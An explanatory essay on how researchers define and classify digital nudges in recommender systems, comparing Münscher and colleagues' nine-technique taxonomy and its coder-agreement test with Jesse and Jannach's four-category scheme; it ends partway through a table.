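# How researchers classify digital nudges in recommender systems

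## What counts as a nudge in a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user from a larger set, such as products on Amazon, films on Netflix or tracks on Spotify. Nobody can look through the whole catalogue, so the short list on the screen has a good deal of influence over what people buy, watch or hear. Behavioural economists call this sort of influence a nudge. Over the past decade researchers have extended the idea from physical settings such as cafeterias to digital ones, and some have tried to classify digital nudges. Any classification depends on what counts as a nudge, and researchers agree on that less than the word's popularity suggests.

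The idea of a nudge rests on choice architecture, the environment in which people make a choice, including how the options are arranged and described. The standard example is a school cafeteria, where somebody has to put the dishes in some order and that order affects what pupils take. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term with their 2008 book *Nudge*, which defines a nudge as "any aspect of the choice architecture" that predictably changes people's behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". *A review of nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) adds two conditions from the same pages of the book. A nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid", and it must work on ordinary humans while a perfectly rational agent would ignore it.

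In a footnote to *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein repeats the sentence from the book and declines to "struggle here over definitional questions". Anyone who studies recommenders has to address those questions, because the condition about rational agents excludes some common interventions. A rational agent would use the information in a "low fat" label on a recipe, so the label would not count as a nudge. Hansen (2016) accepts this consequence in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, where he defines nudges as working independently of factual information and rational argument.

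The recommender literature defines nudges more loosely. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) surveys 87 nudging mechanisms, meaning design changes that a system can make, and sorts them into decision information, decision structure, decision assistance and social decision appeal. It includes plain "informing" among them. There is a good practical reason to include it, because the wording of a message does not settle how the message influences people. Congiu and Moscati give the example of a message that most of your peers have managed to quit smoking. It may tell a smoker that quitting is easier than she thought, which is a rational reason to try. It may also work through a psychological process or bias, in this case the pull to conform. A researcher who counted only psychological influence of this kind as nudging would have to know what happens in each reader's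 head before deciding whether a label is a nudge.

### Two definitions of a digital nudge

*Digital Nudging* (Weinmann, Schneider and vom Brocke, 2016) brought the term to information systems research and defined it as "the use of user-interface design elements to guide people's behavior" wherever people make choices on a screen. One of its examples is the payment app Square, which preselected a tip, so customers who did not want to give one had to tap "no tipping".

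A year later, Meske and Potthoff (2017) objected in *The DINU-Model* that the definition left out free choice and limited nudges to the interface, although the form and content of a message can also nudge. They proposed defining a nudge as a "subtle form of using design, information and interaction elements to guide user ..." that does not restrict the individual's freedom of choice.

The objection about the interface is the weaker of the two. Weinmann and colleagues' own examples include a message reminding students to look at their course material. Mirsch, Lehrer and Jung, in a 2017 paper also titled *Digital Nudging*, use the interface definition too, but they count content and wording as "design elements". Under that reading, the two definitions cover nearly the same designs.

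Definitions of digital nudging differ on free choice, and the difference matters a great deal for recommenders. Meske and Potthoff count only elements that leave the set of options unaltered, but a recommender starts by cutting that set down. The simplest way to cover both free choice and the digital interface is to define a digital nudge as a nudge made from the interface's design, information or interaction elements. A nudge by definition cannot forbid options, so neither can a digital nudge, but researchers still have to decide what counts as forbidding.

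### The list, and what somebody adds to it

A recommendation list can itself be a nudge, and it can also have nudges added to it. Jesse and Jannach argue that a system like Amazon's or Netflix's uses fourteen of their 87 nudging mechanisms just by filtering and ranking items. These fourteen are grouped below by the page feature that produces them.

| Feature of an ordinary recommendation page | Mechanisms in Jesse and Jannach |
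| --- | --- |
| A few items, picked for this user, stand in for the whole catalogue | customized information, simplification, hiding, suggesting alternatives |
| The user has less searching to do | change physical effort, change ease and convenience |
| Items come in a sequence, spread over rows or pages | ordering effects, partition of options and categories, structure complex choices |
| Each item carries a title, tags or a price, some of them emphasised | informing, increase salience of attributes, increase salience of incentives |
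| The page shows what other people liked or bought | following the herd, social influence |

Ordering works because people intuitively give more weight to what they see first. Hiding works because items that the list leaves out or puts far down get little attention. Suggesting alternatives shows the user several candidates, some of which she may not have considered. Following the herd relies on people's tendency to copy the majority, whose choices are visible in counts of likes or purchases.

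"Inherent" fits some of these mechanisms better than others. Ranking always produces an order, and filtering always leaves items out. The two social mechanisms are common on recommendation pages but not essential to recommending, since a list without purchase counts is still a recommendation list. The fourteen labels also describe only about five features. For example, "simplification", "change physical effort" and "change ease and convenience" are hard to tell apart because all three mean that the user searches less.

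An added nudge is an element the page would work without. Jesse and Jannach imagine a recommender that has learned a user's taste for unhealthy food. It truthfully lists the dishes she will probably enjoy, in the algorithm's order, and highlights the healthier ones. According to Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, cues placed beside the list, such as traffic-light nutrition labels, are still the usual form.

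In their own experiments, they put the cue in the sentence that explains why the system recommends an item. Across two studies, 529 people chose among hotels or instant coffees that matched their stated preferences, and only the wording about the options differed between groups. Plain sustainability information in the explanation barely changed people's choices. When the explanation framed the same information, or tied it to what other people choose, the share of sustainable selections rose to 69% and 67%.

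That clean comparison is possible because the nudge was an addition, such as a label, which an experimenter can remove to see what changes. A list, however, always has some order. As Weinmann and colleagues write, "there is no neutral way to present choices." The effect of an inherent nudge such as list order is therefore always relative to some other arrangement, which researchers have to specify when they report the effect.

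An invented page makes the distinction concrete. A recipe site holds 4,000 recipes. One of its users mostly cooks creamy pasta, but told the site when she signed up that she wanted to eat less fat. She opens it and sees ten recipes:

- A lentil soup, the healthiest of the ten, is in the top slot.
- The soup carries a "low fat" label.
- Under it is a preselected box, "add ingredients to basket".
- It also has a badge, "most cooked this week".
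- A line above the list reminds her of the goal she set herself.

Labels, boxes, badges and reminders are plainly additions, but the top slot is harder to classify because something always has to fill it. A soup might be there because the algorithm predicted that the user would like it best, or because the operator moved it up from seventh place for being healthy. The user sees the same page either way. Thaler and Sunstein's definition covers both cases because it includes "any aspect" of the choice architecture and doesn't require intention. Hansen defines a nudge as an attempt to influence people, so only the operator's change can count as a nudge under his definition.

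### The recipes that never appear

The other 3,990 recipes are harder to fit to the definition. They are all still on the site, but the user will probably see none of them. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) describes the same gap in search engines, where users are free in theory to go through hundreds of thousands of results but in practice visit only the first page or two. Yeung readily called this a nudge, but objected to its strength because the software keeps readjusting the choice to the person making it.

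Her usage is consistent with the founding example of a nudge, a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the cake. If making something less visible amounted to forbidding it, the cafeteria would be forbidding cake, and the example would not count as a nudge. Hansen's definition also supports her usage, because it excludes only interventions that work by forbidding "rationally relevant" options and so allows the removal of options that nobody had a reason to want.

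Congiu and Moscati describe an option that influences choices even though it is not worth choosing. A journal offers an online subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and both together for $125. Print alone is pointless at that price, but more people choose the bundle when the print-only option is listed. Removing that option therefore changes behaviour without taking away anything worth having. By the same reasoning, a recommender that shows one lentil soup and leaves out nine near-copies does not restrict users' choices much.

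Weinmann himself takes the opposite view. In an April 2019 interview, printed in full in Meske and Amojo's *Status Quo, Critical Reflection and Road Ahead of Digital Nudging*, he said that using a default to keep people from an option preserves their freedom of choice because the option is still available, while not presenting the option at all restricts that freedom. Jesse and Jannach's survey, the main one in the field, supports both sides. They agree that a personalised filter that removes options entirely would violate Meske and Potthoff's definition, but they also list hiding among the mechanisms inherent in recommenders, and the nudging studies they survey include one, with eight participants, that removed unsuitable content from Twitter feeds.

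The better argument against counting a filter as a nudge is that a nudge must be easy to avoid. Congiu and Moscati point out that avoiding a nudge often depends on knowing that it is there, and that many nudges fail this test. Filters fail it worse than most, because a user can see and untick a preselected box, but nothing on the screen shows that the system left out a recipe.

Chatbots that recommend products can leave an option available in principle but hard to find in practice. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six commercial language models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times per model and category. Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean hiking jackets never appeared. When the prompts described a particular buyer and her needs, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists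 and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. With language taken from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models could name both brands if the user already knew how to describe them, but a chatbot, unlike a recipe site, has no catalogue to browse.

Alexey Voinov, who directs a centre on persuasive systems in Sydney and was the other guest in the 2019 interview, thinks the whole argument is a pretence. He says that if a nudge is meant to change what people freely choose, it makes no sense to insist that the choice stays free: "You cannot be a little pregnant." This is a fair challenge to nudging in general, but it applies equally to the preselected box and the filter, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

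Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge must be easy to avoid, but how easy is a matter of degree. Hansen asks where the objective line is between candy at eye height and candy behind the counter, and nobody has drawn one. A ban is clearly not a nudge. When Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, described his ban on large soda cups as a nudge, Thaler tweeted that "a BAN is not a NUDGE". For anything less than a ban, a sensible reading is that a filter remains a nudge as long as the user knows there are more items and can reach them in a step or two, through a search box or a "show all" link. It stops being a nudge when the item is also missing from the search results, or when the user has no way of learning that it exists. The recipe page meets this standard if its search works, but the chatbots in Malthouse and colleagues' test probably do not, because they ran with web search switched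 off.

### Does a nudge have to help the user?

Jesse and Jannach write that nudging in Thaler and Sunstein's sense is "always done to the benefit of people". They apply this in a footnote, saying it is unclear whether the "Amazon's Choice" mark is a nudge, because the marked product may not be the best one for the buyer.

None of the four conditions in the definition requires a nudge to benefit the chooser. That aim comes from libertarian paternalism, the policy that Thaler and Sunstein built on nudges, which seeks to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". For Hansen, a nudge need not serve the person's declared interests, but one that does is also libertarian paternalism. He notes that people commonly say supermarkets nudge their customers, though supermarkets are not libertarian paternalists. Congiu and Moscati also recognise nudges that serve society and commercial nudges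 that benefit both retailer and customer, alongside those that serve the chooser.

Weinmann and colleagues said in 2016 that nudges *should* help people, and observed that some low-cost airlines use them to sell non-essential extras. By 2019 Weinmann wanted the definition itself to say so. Even as part of the definition, this would be a rule for designers, so an airline that broke it would still be nudging.

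For classifying designs, it is better not to require that a nudge benefit the user. The badge on the lentil soup looks the same whether the site added it for the user's health or to clear a surplus of lentils, so a coder cannot tell the motive from the page. The drawback is that the definition then includes designs that work against the user. Some of these are dark patterns, which are interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or impair their free choice.

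### What a classification is for

Designers use lists of nudges to choose which ones to apply. Meske and Potthoff compiled theirs for designers who have settled on a goal and need a way to reach it. Researchers use the lists to find gaps. Jesse and Jannach compared their 87 mechanisms with the 18 that earlier work on recommenders had examined, and proposed the remaining 69 as topics for future research.

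A classification needs to be stricter when it is used to compare and pool studies. An average effect for "defaults" is meaningful only if all the experiments behind it tested defaults, and Jesse and Jannach found researchers describing much the same things as tools, techniques, principles, elements or nudges. Regulators also need categories, often narrower ones than they get. Michael Sobolev and Vedran Lesic, writing in Competition Policy International's *Behavioral Economics* (2022), use "online choice architecture" to cover default settings, notifications, personalisation and recommender systems, so a rule against everything the term covers would affect most of the internet.

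The usual test of a classification is whether its categories are mutually exclusive (no nudge fits more than one) and exhaustive (every nudge fits at least one). A scheme can pass this test without being useful, since one with the single category "nudge" passes, and adding an "other" category makes any scheme exhaustive. Mutual exclusivity is usually harder to achieve. For example, a "Most cooked this week" badge on a soup gives information about the soup and also reports what other people do. Two careful coders could put the badge in different categories, and each coder's choice would determine which category's average included an experiment on it.

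## Where did information, structure and assistance come from as categories?

Three of the four categories for recommender systems come from a paper about nudges in general. The fourth, social decision appeal, was added later. The paper, *A review and taxonomy of choice architecture techniques* (Münscher, Vetter and Scheuerle, 2016), sorted tested interventions into nine groups and placed each group under decision information, decision structure or decision assistance. It appeared online in 2015 and in print a year later. Vetter reprinted an earlier version in his doctoral thesis, *Possibilities, boundaries, and consequences of choice architecture* (2016), and commented frankly on the method.

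The three researchers called their nine groups techniques. A technique is broader than a single nudging mechanism. "Change choice defaults", for instance, covers both a preselected green electricity tariff and an office printer that prints double-sided unless the user changes the setting.

Lists of nudges already existed, some with mnemonic names such as MINDSPACE and EAST. Vetter objected that their makers had followed no stated method and had probably relied on intuition and experience. He also doubted that a definition alone could settle what a nudge is. Sunstein had written that "even weather can count as a nudge", and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had concluded that a concept this wide was meaningless. Vetter and his colleagues wanted to sharpen the concept by collecting tested examples and seeing what kinds there were. They sorted the examples by what the designer changes rather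 than by the psychological effect behind it, because a designer who cannot set a default may still be free to reword a message.

### From 127 interventions to nine techniques

The researchers collected 127 tested interventions from academic publications and from reports by organisations such as the British government's Behavioural Insights Team and MIT's poverty research centre, the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab. If they found an example in a blog, they checked the original publication before including it. They then rewrote every case in one format that recorded who was involved, what behaviour the designers wanted, what the designers did, and how behaviour changed.

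Next, the three researchers went through the cases one at a time, using inductive category development. Each new case could fit an existing category, require revising a category's definition, or require a new category. All three researchers discussed the cases.

Three of the researchers' own examples, in an invented order, show how this works. Suppose the first case is an appeal for blood donors that talks about preventing deaths instead of saving lives. The researchers create a first category for reworded messages. The second case is a simplified explanation of financial aid for college. It also changes the form of the information while keeping the content, so they widen the category from rewording to "translate information". The third is an energy supplier that provides green electricity unless the customer asks for something else. This doesn't translate information, so the researchers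 need a new category for defaults.

They stopped when all the remaining cases fitted categories they already had. Qualitative researchers call this point saturation. The result was nine techniques:

| Category | Technique | One of the paper's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision information | A1 Translate information | Giving owners of very small businesses rules of thumb for managing money |
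| | A2 Make information visible | Putting a coloured hygiene label on a restaurant's front door |
| | A3 Provide social reference point | Telling hotel guests that other guests reuse their towels |
| Decision structure | B1 Change choice defaults | Changing the temperature to which office thermostats are set by default |
| | B2 Change option-related effort | Delivering fertiliser to farmers so that they need not fetch it |
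| | B3 Change range or composition of options | Listing a charity's purposes separately instead of naming one overall goal |
| | B4 Change option consequences | Charging shoppers five cents for a bag |
| Decision assistance | C1 Provide reminders | Sending bank customers text messages about saving |
| | C2 Facilitate commitment | Running a website where people formalise a promise and set a penalty for breaking it |

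Saturation is limited evidence that the categories are complete, because it depends on how broad they are and which nudges were sampled. A category like "change range or composition of options" can cover many different nudges. Vetter says the sample is not representative and does not include every tested nudge. The paper's examples come mostly from fields like health, saving, energy use and development aid. None involves software that ranks items for a user, so the procedure had no examples from which to derive a category for ranking.

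Vetter accepts that the method leaves room for the researchers' own judgement. He considered an alternative, multidimensional scaling, in which people rate how similar pairs of nudges are and a statistical procedure finds the dimensions behind their ratings. He rejected it because people can hardly compare things on more than two or three dimensions at once, so scaling would have yielded too few distinctions to help anyone design a nudge.

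The case-by-case procedure explains the origin of the nine techniques better than it explains the origin of the three categories above them. Münscher and colleagues do not describe deriving the categories from the cases. They "suggest" them, and explain that they "reflect different streams in the judgment and decision making literature". The categories, which are the part of the classification that recommender researchers adopted, therefore seem to come at least as much from the existing literature as from the 127 cases.

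Vetter found some support for the three categories in a scheme by Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, who divide nudges into those that trigger mental shortcuts, those that block them, and those that inform. He matches these to structure, assistance and information respectively, but concedes that this doesn't properly validate the categories. The match is also loose, because rewording an appeal belongs to decision information but, according to the paper, may work by triggering loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

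### Decision information

This category comes from research on how people handle the information they are given. Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people have neither the knowledge nor the computing power to work out their best choice, an idea known as bounded rationality. Later researchers studied how people represent a problem before they decide. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, but people tended to prefer the certain option when the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, and the gamble when they described them as lives lost.

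Münscher and colleagues use the information category for techniques that change how people receive information relevant to a decision without changing the options. Translating information changes its form. Making information visible gives people information they did not have, such as their household's current electricity use. A social reference point can be the behaviour of a majority or of a respected individual. One of the paper's examples is a project in Bangladesh that used opinion leaders to win acceptance for healthier cooking stoves.

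Translating information and making it visible can look alike, so Münscher and colleagues add a rule that a reworded message must not reveal anything new. They apply the rule loosely enough to include an example from Grant and Hofmann (2011), who changed a hospital's appeal for hand-washing to stress the patients' health instead of the staff's own. A strict definition of framing would exclude this case because the two versions make different claims and are not logically equivalent. Münscher and colleagues include it because both versions describe the same behaviour and rely on the same fact, that hygiene prevents disease.

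Another of their examples fits less well. Fryer and colleagues (2012) gave teachers their end-of-year bonus in advance and required them to pay it back if they performed poorly. Münscher and colleagues count this as translating information because it turns a possible gain into a possible loss. But the teachers also received the money months earlier. Elsewhere, Münscher and colleagues treat a change in the timing of a payment as a change in effort, which belongs to decision structure, so a coder could defend either category.

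The rule for simplification is clearer. Putting information into plain language or easier numbers counts as translating it, so it belongs under information, as does shortening each recipe's description on a recipe site. Shortening the list of recipes may save the user as much effort, but it counts as structure because it changes what they can choose from.

### Decision structure

Many models of decision-making assume that people compare options or their attributes. A full comparison is often impossible, so researchers have described simpler strategies. Someone who satisfices takes an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Someone who follows a lexicographic rule picks the option that scores highest on the attribute they care about most. A satisficer going down a list may well choose differently if the order changes, even if the descriptions stay the same. Münscher and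 colleagues define decision structure as "the arrangement of options and the decision making format", and they include the effort and consequences attached to each option.

The technique for defaults also covers prompted choice, in which the designer removes the default and people have to decide for themselves. Münscher and colleagues recommend this when people's needs differ too much for any single default to suit them. Anyone who pools experiments under the label "default" therefore needs to separate designs that set a default from those that remove it.

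Physical and financial effort belong to the structure category, but mental effort belongs to information, because a designer reduces it by presenting the information differently. The change in effort must be small. A change large enough to rationally justify a different choice would not be a nudge.

"Financial effort" is the researchers' own term for how costly a payment feels when the amount stays the same. In an experiment, Breman (2011) asked one group of donors to give more immediately and let another group promise to give more from a future date. Donations rose by 32% more in the second group. An intervention that changes the final price is an ordinary incentive and falls outside the scheme.

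The technique "change range or composition of options" covers decoys, such as an unattractive print-only subscription that makes a journal's bundle look good. It also covers how options are grouped. People tend to spread their money or choices evenly across the categories they see, so a designer can raise the share of healthy food they choose by dividing it into more categories.

"Change option consequences" comes closest to breaking the definition of a nudge, which rules out significant economic incentives. Münscher and colleagues allow only "micro-incentives", such as a five-cent charge for a shopping bag but not a 35% price cut. They admit that the line is hard to draw, and they defend the five-cent charge as insignificant to middle-class shoppers. By that reasoning, the same charge could be a real cost to a poorer customer rather than a nudge. The technique also includes social consequences.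 In the Grameen model of microcredit, each member of a group gets a loan only after the previous borrower has repaid, so anyone who fails to repay has to face the people still waiting.

### Decision assistance

The third strand of research concerns people who know what they want but fail to do it, which psychologists call the gap between intention and behaviour. Vetter reports that in Germany in 2014, 68% of the population were willing to donate organs but 28% had a donor card. Better information about the options would not help people who have already made up their minds. Münscher and colleagues therefore made a separate category for designs that help people follow through, either by reminding them or by letting them commit in advance.

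A reminder moves something the user already knows into or out of her attention, while making information visible tells her something new. On the invented recipe page, the line about the user's own goal of eating less fat is a reminder. The "low fat" label on the lentil soup makes information visible if she did not know that the soup was low in fat, and is a reminder if she did. The category therefore depends on what the user already knows, which a coder cannot see.

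Reminders also include making unwanted options less noticeable. For example, a restaurant can put unhealthy dishes in the middle of the menu, because diners more often choose what comes first or last. Münscher and colleagues list this under reminders, and so under decision assistance, although menu order is plainly an "arrangement of options", which is how they define decision structure. Moving the soup to the top slot in a recommender would raise the same problem, because it makes the soup more noticeable, like a reminder, and saves the user some scrolling, like a reduction in physical effort.

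Commitment can be private or public. A smoker makes a private commitment if she deposits money that she will lose by smoking, and a public one if she tells her friends that she is quitting. Public commitment probably works partly through social pressure, as do the social consequences that belong to decision structure. Münscher and colleagues put them in separate categories because the designer gives people an opportunity to make a promise in the first case and attaches other people's reactions to an option in the second.

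### Would other people sort the cases in the same way?

Because many cases were borderline, the researchers tested whether other people could use their categories. Four coders, two women and two men, received written definitions and examples. They practised on 20 examples, and then each sorted the same random 55 of the 127 interventions in the same order.

All four coders chose the same technique for 26 of the 55 interventions (47%), and at least three agreed on 40 (73%). In three cases, every coder chose a different technique. In the other 12, no more than two coders agreed on any one technique. Four coders make six pairs. All six pairs agree in a unanimous case, three agree when one coder dissents, and one or two agree in each of those 12 cases. The average pair therefore agreed on between 64% and 67% of the interventions.

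A raw percentage like this can mislead, because coders sometimes agree by luck. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, the tutorial that Münscher and colleagues followed, gives a striking example. Two coders who each label 10% of patients "depressed" at random, without looking at them, will agree on 82% of the patients. The usual correction is kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

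κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own label totals but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders sort 100 nudges into the three categories, with these invented results:

| | A: information | A: structure | A: assistance | Total for B |
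| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **B: information** | 45 | 11 | 4 | 60 |
| **B: structure** | 3 | 16 | 1 | 20 |
| **B: assistance** | 2 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total for A** | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The coders agree on the cases along the diagonal, which add up to 45 + 16 + 15 = 76, so Po is 0.76. Pe is the sum, across categories, of the product of the two coders' shares. Coder A used "information" for 50% of the nudges and coder B for 60%, so they would both choose it by chance in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases. The same calculation gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% for structure and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% for assistance, so Pe is 0.40. Kappa is the coders' agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, or (0.76 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.60.

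Münscher and colleagues calculated kappa for each of the six pairs of coders. The values ranged from .56 to .65, with a mean of .60. The real coders reached .60 with less raw agreement than the invented pair because they had nine techniques to choose from, which made chance agreement less likely.

The paper also states that the probability of complete agreement by chance is only 0.14% per case. This figure is (1/9)³, because each of the other three coders has a one-in-nine chance of matching the first coder's choice. The calculation assumes that coders use all nine techniques equally often, so the exact figure is unreliable. If one technique took 40% of the labels and the other eight took 7.5% each, four random coders would agree completely in about 2.6% of cases. That is still far below the observed 47%, so luck does not explain the result.

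Better-than-chance agreement is a low standard for a classification, and researchers disagree about how good a kappa of .60 is. Münscher and colleagues call it "moderate to substantial", using a scale by Landis and Koch on which "substantial" begins at .61. According to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of medical research, Landis and Koch themselves described their cut-offs as arbitrary. The communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff is stricter. Hallgren reports that he would discount conclusions from any variable with a kappa below .67, though he recognised that the acceptable level depends on the study. McHugh, writing for clinical researchers, considers anything below .60 inadequate.

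McHugh also questions kappa because it assumes that coders guess on every item. If trained coders rarely guess, the raw percentage of agreement may be the fairer measure, and many textbooks set the minimum at 80%. The coders in this test had practised and had definitions in front of them, but they agreed only about two-thirds of the time. On either measure, one person's label for a nudge is too uncertain to rely on. Researchers who want to pool studies by technique should have at least two people code each study and settle any disagreements.

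The coders sorted interventions from the same collection that the researchers had used to write the definitions, so the test did not check whether the scheme works on new material. The agreement figures are also for the nine techniques, not the three categories. Raw agreement on the categories cannot be lower, because two coders who disagree about whether a case translates information or makes it visible still agree that it belongs under information. Kappa could be higher or lower, because chance agreement also rises when there are fewer categories.

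### Ideal types

Münscher and colleagues describe their nine techniques as ideal types that occur in various combinations in practice, and they write that telling them apart "is ultimately an issue of definition". For example, they cite Save More Tomorrow under both defaults and financial effort. In this pension programme by Thaler and Benartzi, employees agree to save more at a later date. A coder who has to choose a single technique for such a programme must leave part of it out, and mixed cases like this may have caused some of the disagreement in the test.

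They also expected new evidence to expand the scheme, mainly by adding variants within the nine techniques. The lead author's later work made larger changes. In *Choice architecture techniques*, Münscher (2024) again reviewed studies from various fields, this time to see what might apply to dealings between businesses, and arrived at five groups. Four of them are adding information from outside the situation, encouraging a particular way of comparing options, presenting options in new ways, and reworking the set of options. The fifth, creating "internal states that push toward a target choice", describes something in the chooser's mind, whereas the earlier paper had set out to sort nudges by their design. Reminders and commitments, which had their own category in the earlier paper, don't clearly fit any of the five groups.

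## How was the four-category classification for recommender systems made?

Jesse and Jannach, of the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, applied Münscher and colleagues' three categories to recommender systems and added a fourth. They posted their survey as a preprint in November 2020, and the journal *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* published it in 2021.

Münscher and colleagues had sorted tested interventions, whereas Jesse and Jannach collected and sorted the names that other researchers had given to ways of nudging. This method can cover many kinds of nudges quickly, but researchers often use different names for the same design, and some name a nudge after the psychological effect that is supposed to explain it. Most of the classification's weaknesses come from sorting names instead of interventions.

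### From 111 papers to 87 mechanisms

The two researchers searched nine libraries, including Web of Science, SpringerLink, IEEE Xplore and MEDLINE/PubMed. They looked for papers that combined "nudge", "nudging", "digital nudge" or "digital nudging" with "recommender" or "recommender systems". After reading titles and abstracts, they kept papers that were published after 2008, described a nudge and linked it to recommendations in some way. They chose 2008 because Thaler and Sunstein's book came out that year.

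They then used citation snowballing, following the citations of the papers already collected to find more. This added work on digital nudging that was unrelated to recommenders. The two steps produced 111 papers, and 63 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers.

The survey's list of libraries does not include the ACM Digital Library. This is an odd gap in a search for research on recommenders, because that library holds the proceedings of the field's main meeting, the ACM Conference on Recommender Systems. Snowballing filled some of the gap, and the survey does cover, for instance, an experiment on healthier recipes published at ACM's information retrieval conference.

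Jesse and Jannach also included some mechanisms that others would call "persuasive cues". Other researchers separate nudging from persuasion, sometimes on ethical grounds, but Jesse and Jannach thought the two were too hard to distinguish because both aim to influence people's decisions.

The 63 papers yielded 87 nudging mechanisms. The survey gives no rule for deciding when two names refer to the same mechanism, and reports no test of whether other people would sort the names the same way. Münscher and colleagues ran such a test on their nine techniques, and their coders reached an average kappa of only .60. Agreement could easily be lower for the survey's thirteen subcategories, which are less explicitly defined.

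The survey's appendix cites only one source for 42 of the 87 mechanisms. For five of these, the source is a four-page paper by Brown (2019) about encouraging software developers to take certain actions. One of the five has the puzzling name "apprehensive" and means letting users make the same decision in several places.

### Thirteen subcategories

The four categories are divided into 13 subcategories, which include all nine techniques of Münscher and colleagues. Eight of these techniques stayed in their original categories, and "provide social reference point" moved from decision information to the new category, social decision appeal.

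Jesse and Jannach added the other four. "Increase salience" and "increase reputation of messenger" come from MINDSPACE, a 2010 list of influences on behaviour by Paul Dolan and colleagues, in which the S stands for salience and the M for messenger. "Instigate empathy" comes from a 2019 review of nudges in human-computer interaction by Ana Caraban and colleagues, and from a 2016 article by Sunstein. Jesse and Jannach name no earlier source for the last addition, "use insights from human behavior", which they made for mechanisms that relate directly to a single psychological phenomenon. In their appendix, they call the same group "phrasing of information", which suggests something quite different.

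| Category | Subcategory | Mechanisms | Origin | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision information | Translate information | 4 | Münscher and colleagues | Simplification; explaining something difficult through something familiar |
| | Increase salience of information | 6 | New, from MINDSPACE | Highlighting an option; making an undesirable option harder to see |
| | Make information visible | 13 | Münscher and colleagues | Warning; providing feedback; suggesting alternatives |
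| | Phrasing of information | 19 | New | Framing; decoy effect; limited time window |
| Decision structure | Change choice defaults | 5 | Münscher and colleagues | Setting defaults; automatic enrolment; prompted choice |
| | Change option-related effort | 8 | Münscher and colleagues | Reducing paperwork; creating friction |
| | Change range or composition of options | 6 | Münscher and colleagues | Order effects; partition of options; decision staging |
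| | Change option consequences | 3 | Münscher and colleagues | Micro-incentives; changing social consequences |
| Decision assistance | Provide reminders | 4 | Münscher and colleagues | Reminding of a goal; tutorial |
| | Facilitate commitment | 8 | Münscher and colleagues | Precommitment; just-in-time suggestions; public commitment |
| Social decision appeal | Provide social reference point | 5 | Münscher and colleagues, moved from information | Following the herd; referring to an opinion leader |
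| | Increase reputation of messenger | 2 | New, from MINDSPACE | Messenger effect; expecting error |
| | Instigate empathy | 4 | New, from Caraban and colleagues and Sunstein | A character that reacts to the user's behaviour; moral suasion |

The salience group is an improvement for recommenders. Münscher and colleagues had counted an out-of-the-way place on a menu as a kind of reminder, which few people would expect. In the newer list, using colour or a larger picture to make a recipe stand out belongs to salience, while moving it up the page is an order effect, which belongs to decision structure. The lentil soup at the top of the invented recipe page is therefore clearly a decision-structure nudge.

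"Phrasing of information" is the largest group and the least coherent. It contains changes of wording, such as framing, but also the decoy effect, which Jesse and Jannach describe as adding an inferior alternative to a set of options. Adding an alternative changes the options, but nudges in the decision information category are supposed to leave the options unchanged. Münscher and colleagues had put decoys under decision structure, where they fit. Researchers who want to pool experiments on decoys should move them back to that category.

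### Why do social cues have their own category?

Münscher and colleagues classified telling hotel guests that other guests reuse their towels as a way of giving information. Jesse and Jannach agree that such a message changes the information displayed, but they separate it from other information because of its "emotional and social implications". They assume that people tend to do what others did in the same situation.

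Jesse and Jannach called the category "decision affection" in their November 2020 preprint. In the revised version, they renamed it "social decision appeal" and added the practical argument that they had found it difficult to place social or emotional mechanisms in the existing taxonomies without losing detail. Their example was moral suasion, by which they mean adding fun or a sense of responsibility that the user might act on.

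The survey's first three categories separate nudges mainly by what the designer does, but the fourth by what the nudge means to the person who sees it. Because of this inconsistency, the "most cooked this week" badge on the soup meets the definitions of both decision information and social decision appeal. The survey implies that such nudges belong in the social category but gives no explicit rule.

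The social decision appeal category would be clearer if it covered any nudge whose message is about other people or appears to come from a particular person or character. Anyone can check this on the screen without guessing at feelings. The badge would belong in the category, but a plain "low fat" label would not. Designers also have good reason to group these nudges, because a recommender usually has records of what thousands of other users chose and, unlike a hotel with a towel sign, can easily produce a popularity cue for almost any item.

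Even with this rule, the category's present contents would need some tidying. "Expecting error" means being forgiving when users make mistakes. An undo button would qualify, and Jesse and Jannach include the mechanism on the grounds that tolerance improves the messenger's reputation. Meanwhile, several plainly social mechanisms are in other categories:

- Letting a user's friends know what she decided belongs to decision structure.
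- Reminding her of what society expects belongs to decision assistance.
- Having her commit to something in public also belongs to decision assistance.

These three placements follow the older scheme, so an average effect for "social decision appeal" would leave out a good part of social influence. It also would not be directly comparable with an average from Münscher and colleagues' three categories. A researcher can easily move social reference points back into information, but would have to place the messenger and empathy groups one by one because they have no counterpart in the older scheme.

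### Do the numbers add up?

The category sizes Jesse and Jannach give in the body of their survey don't match the counts from the full list of mechanisms in the appendix.

| Category | Size according to the text | Mechanisms listed in the appendix | Mechanisms counted as studied in recommenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision information | "about half" | 42 | 11 |
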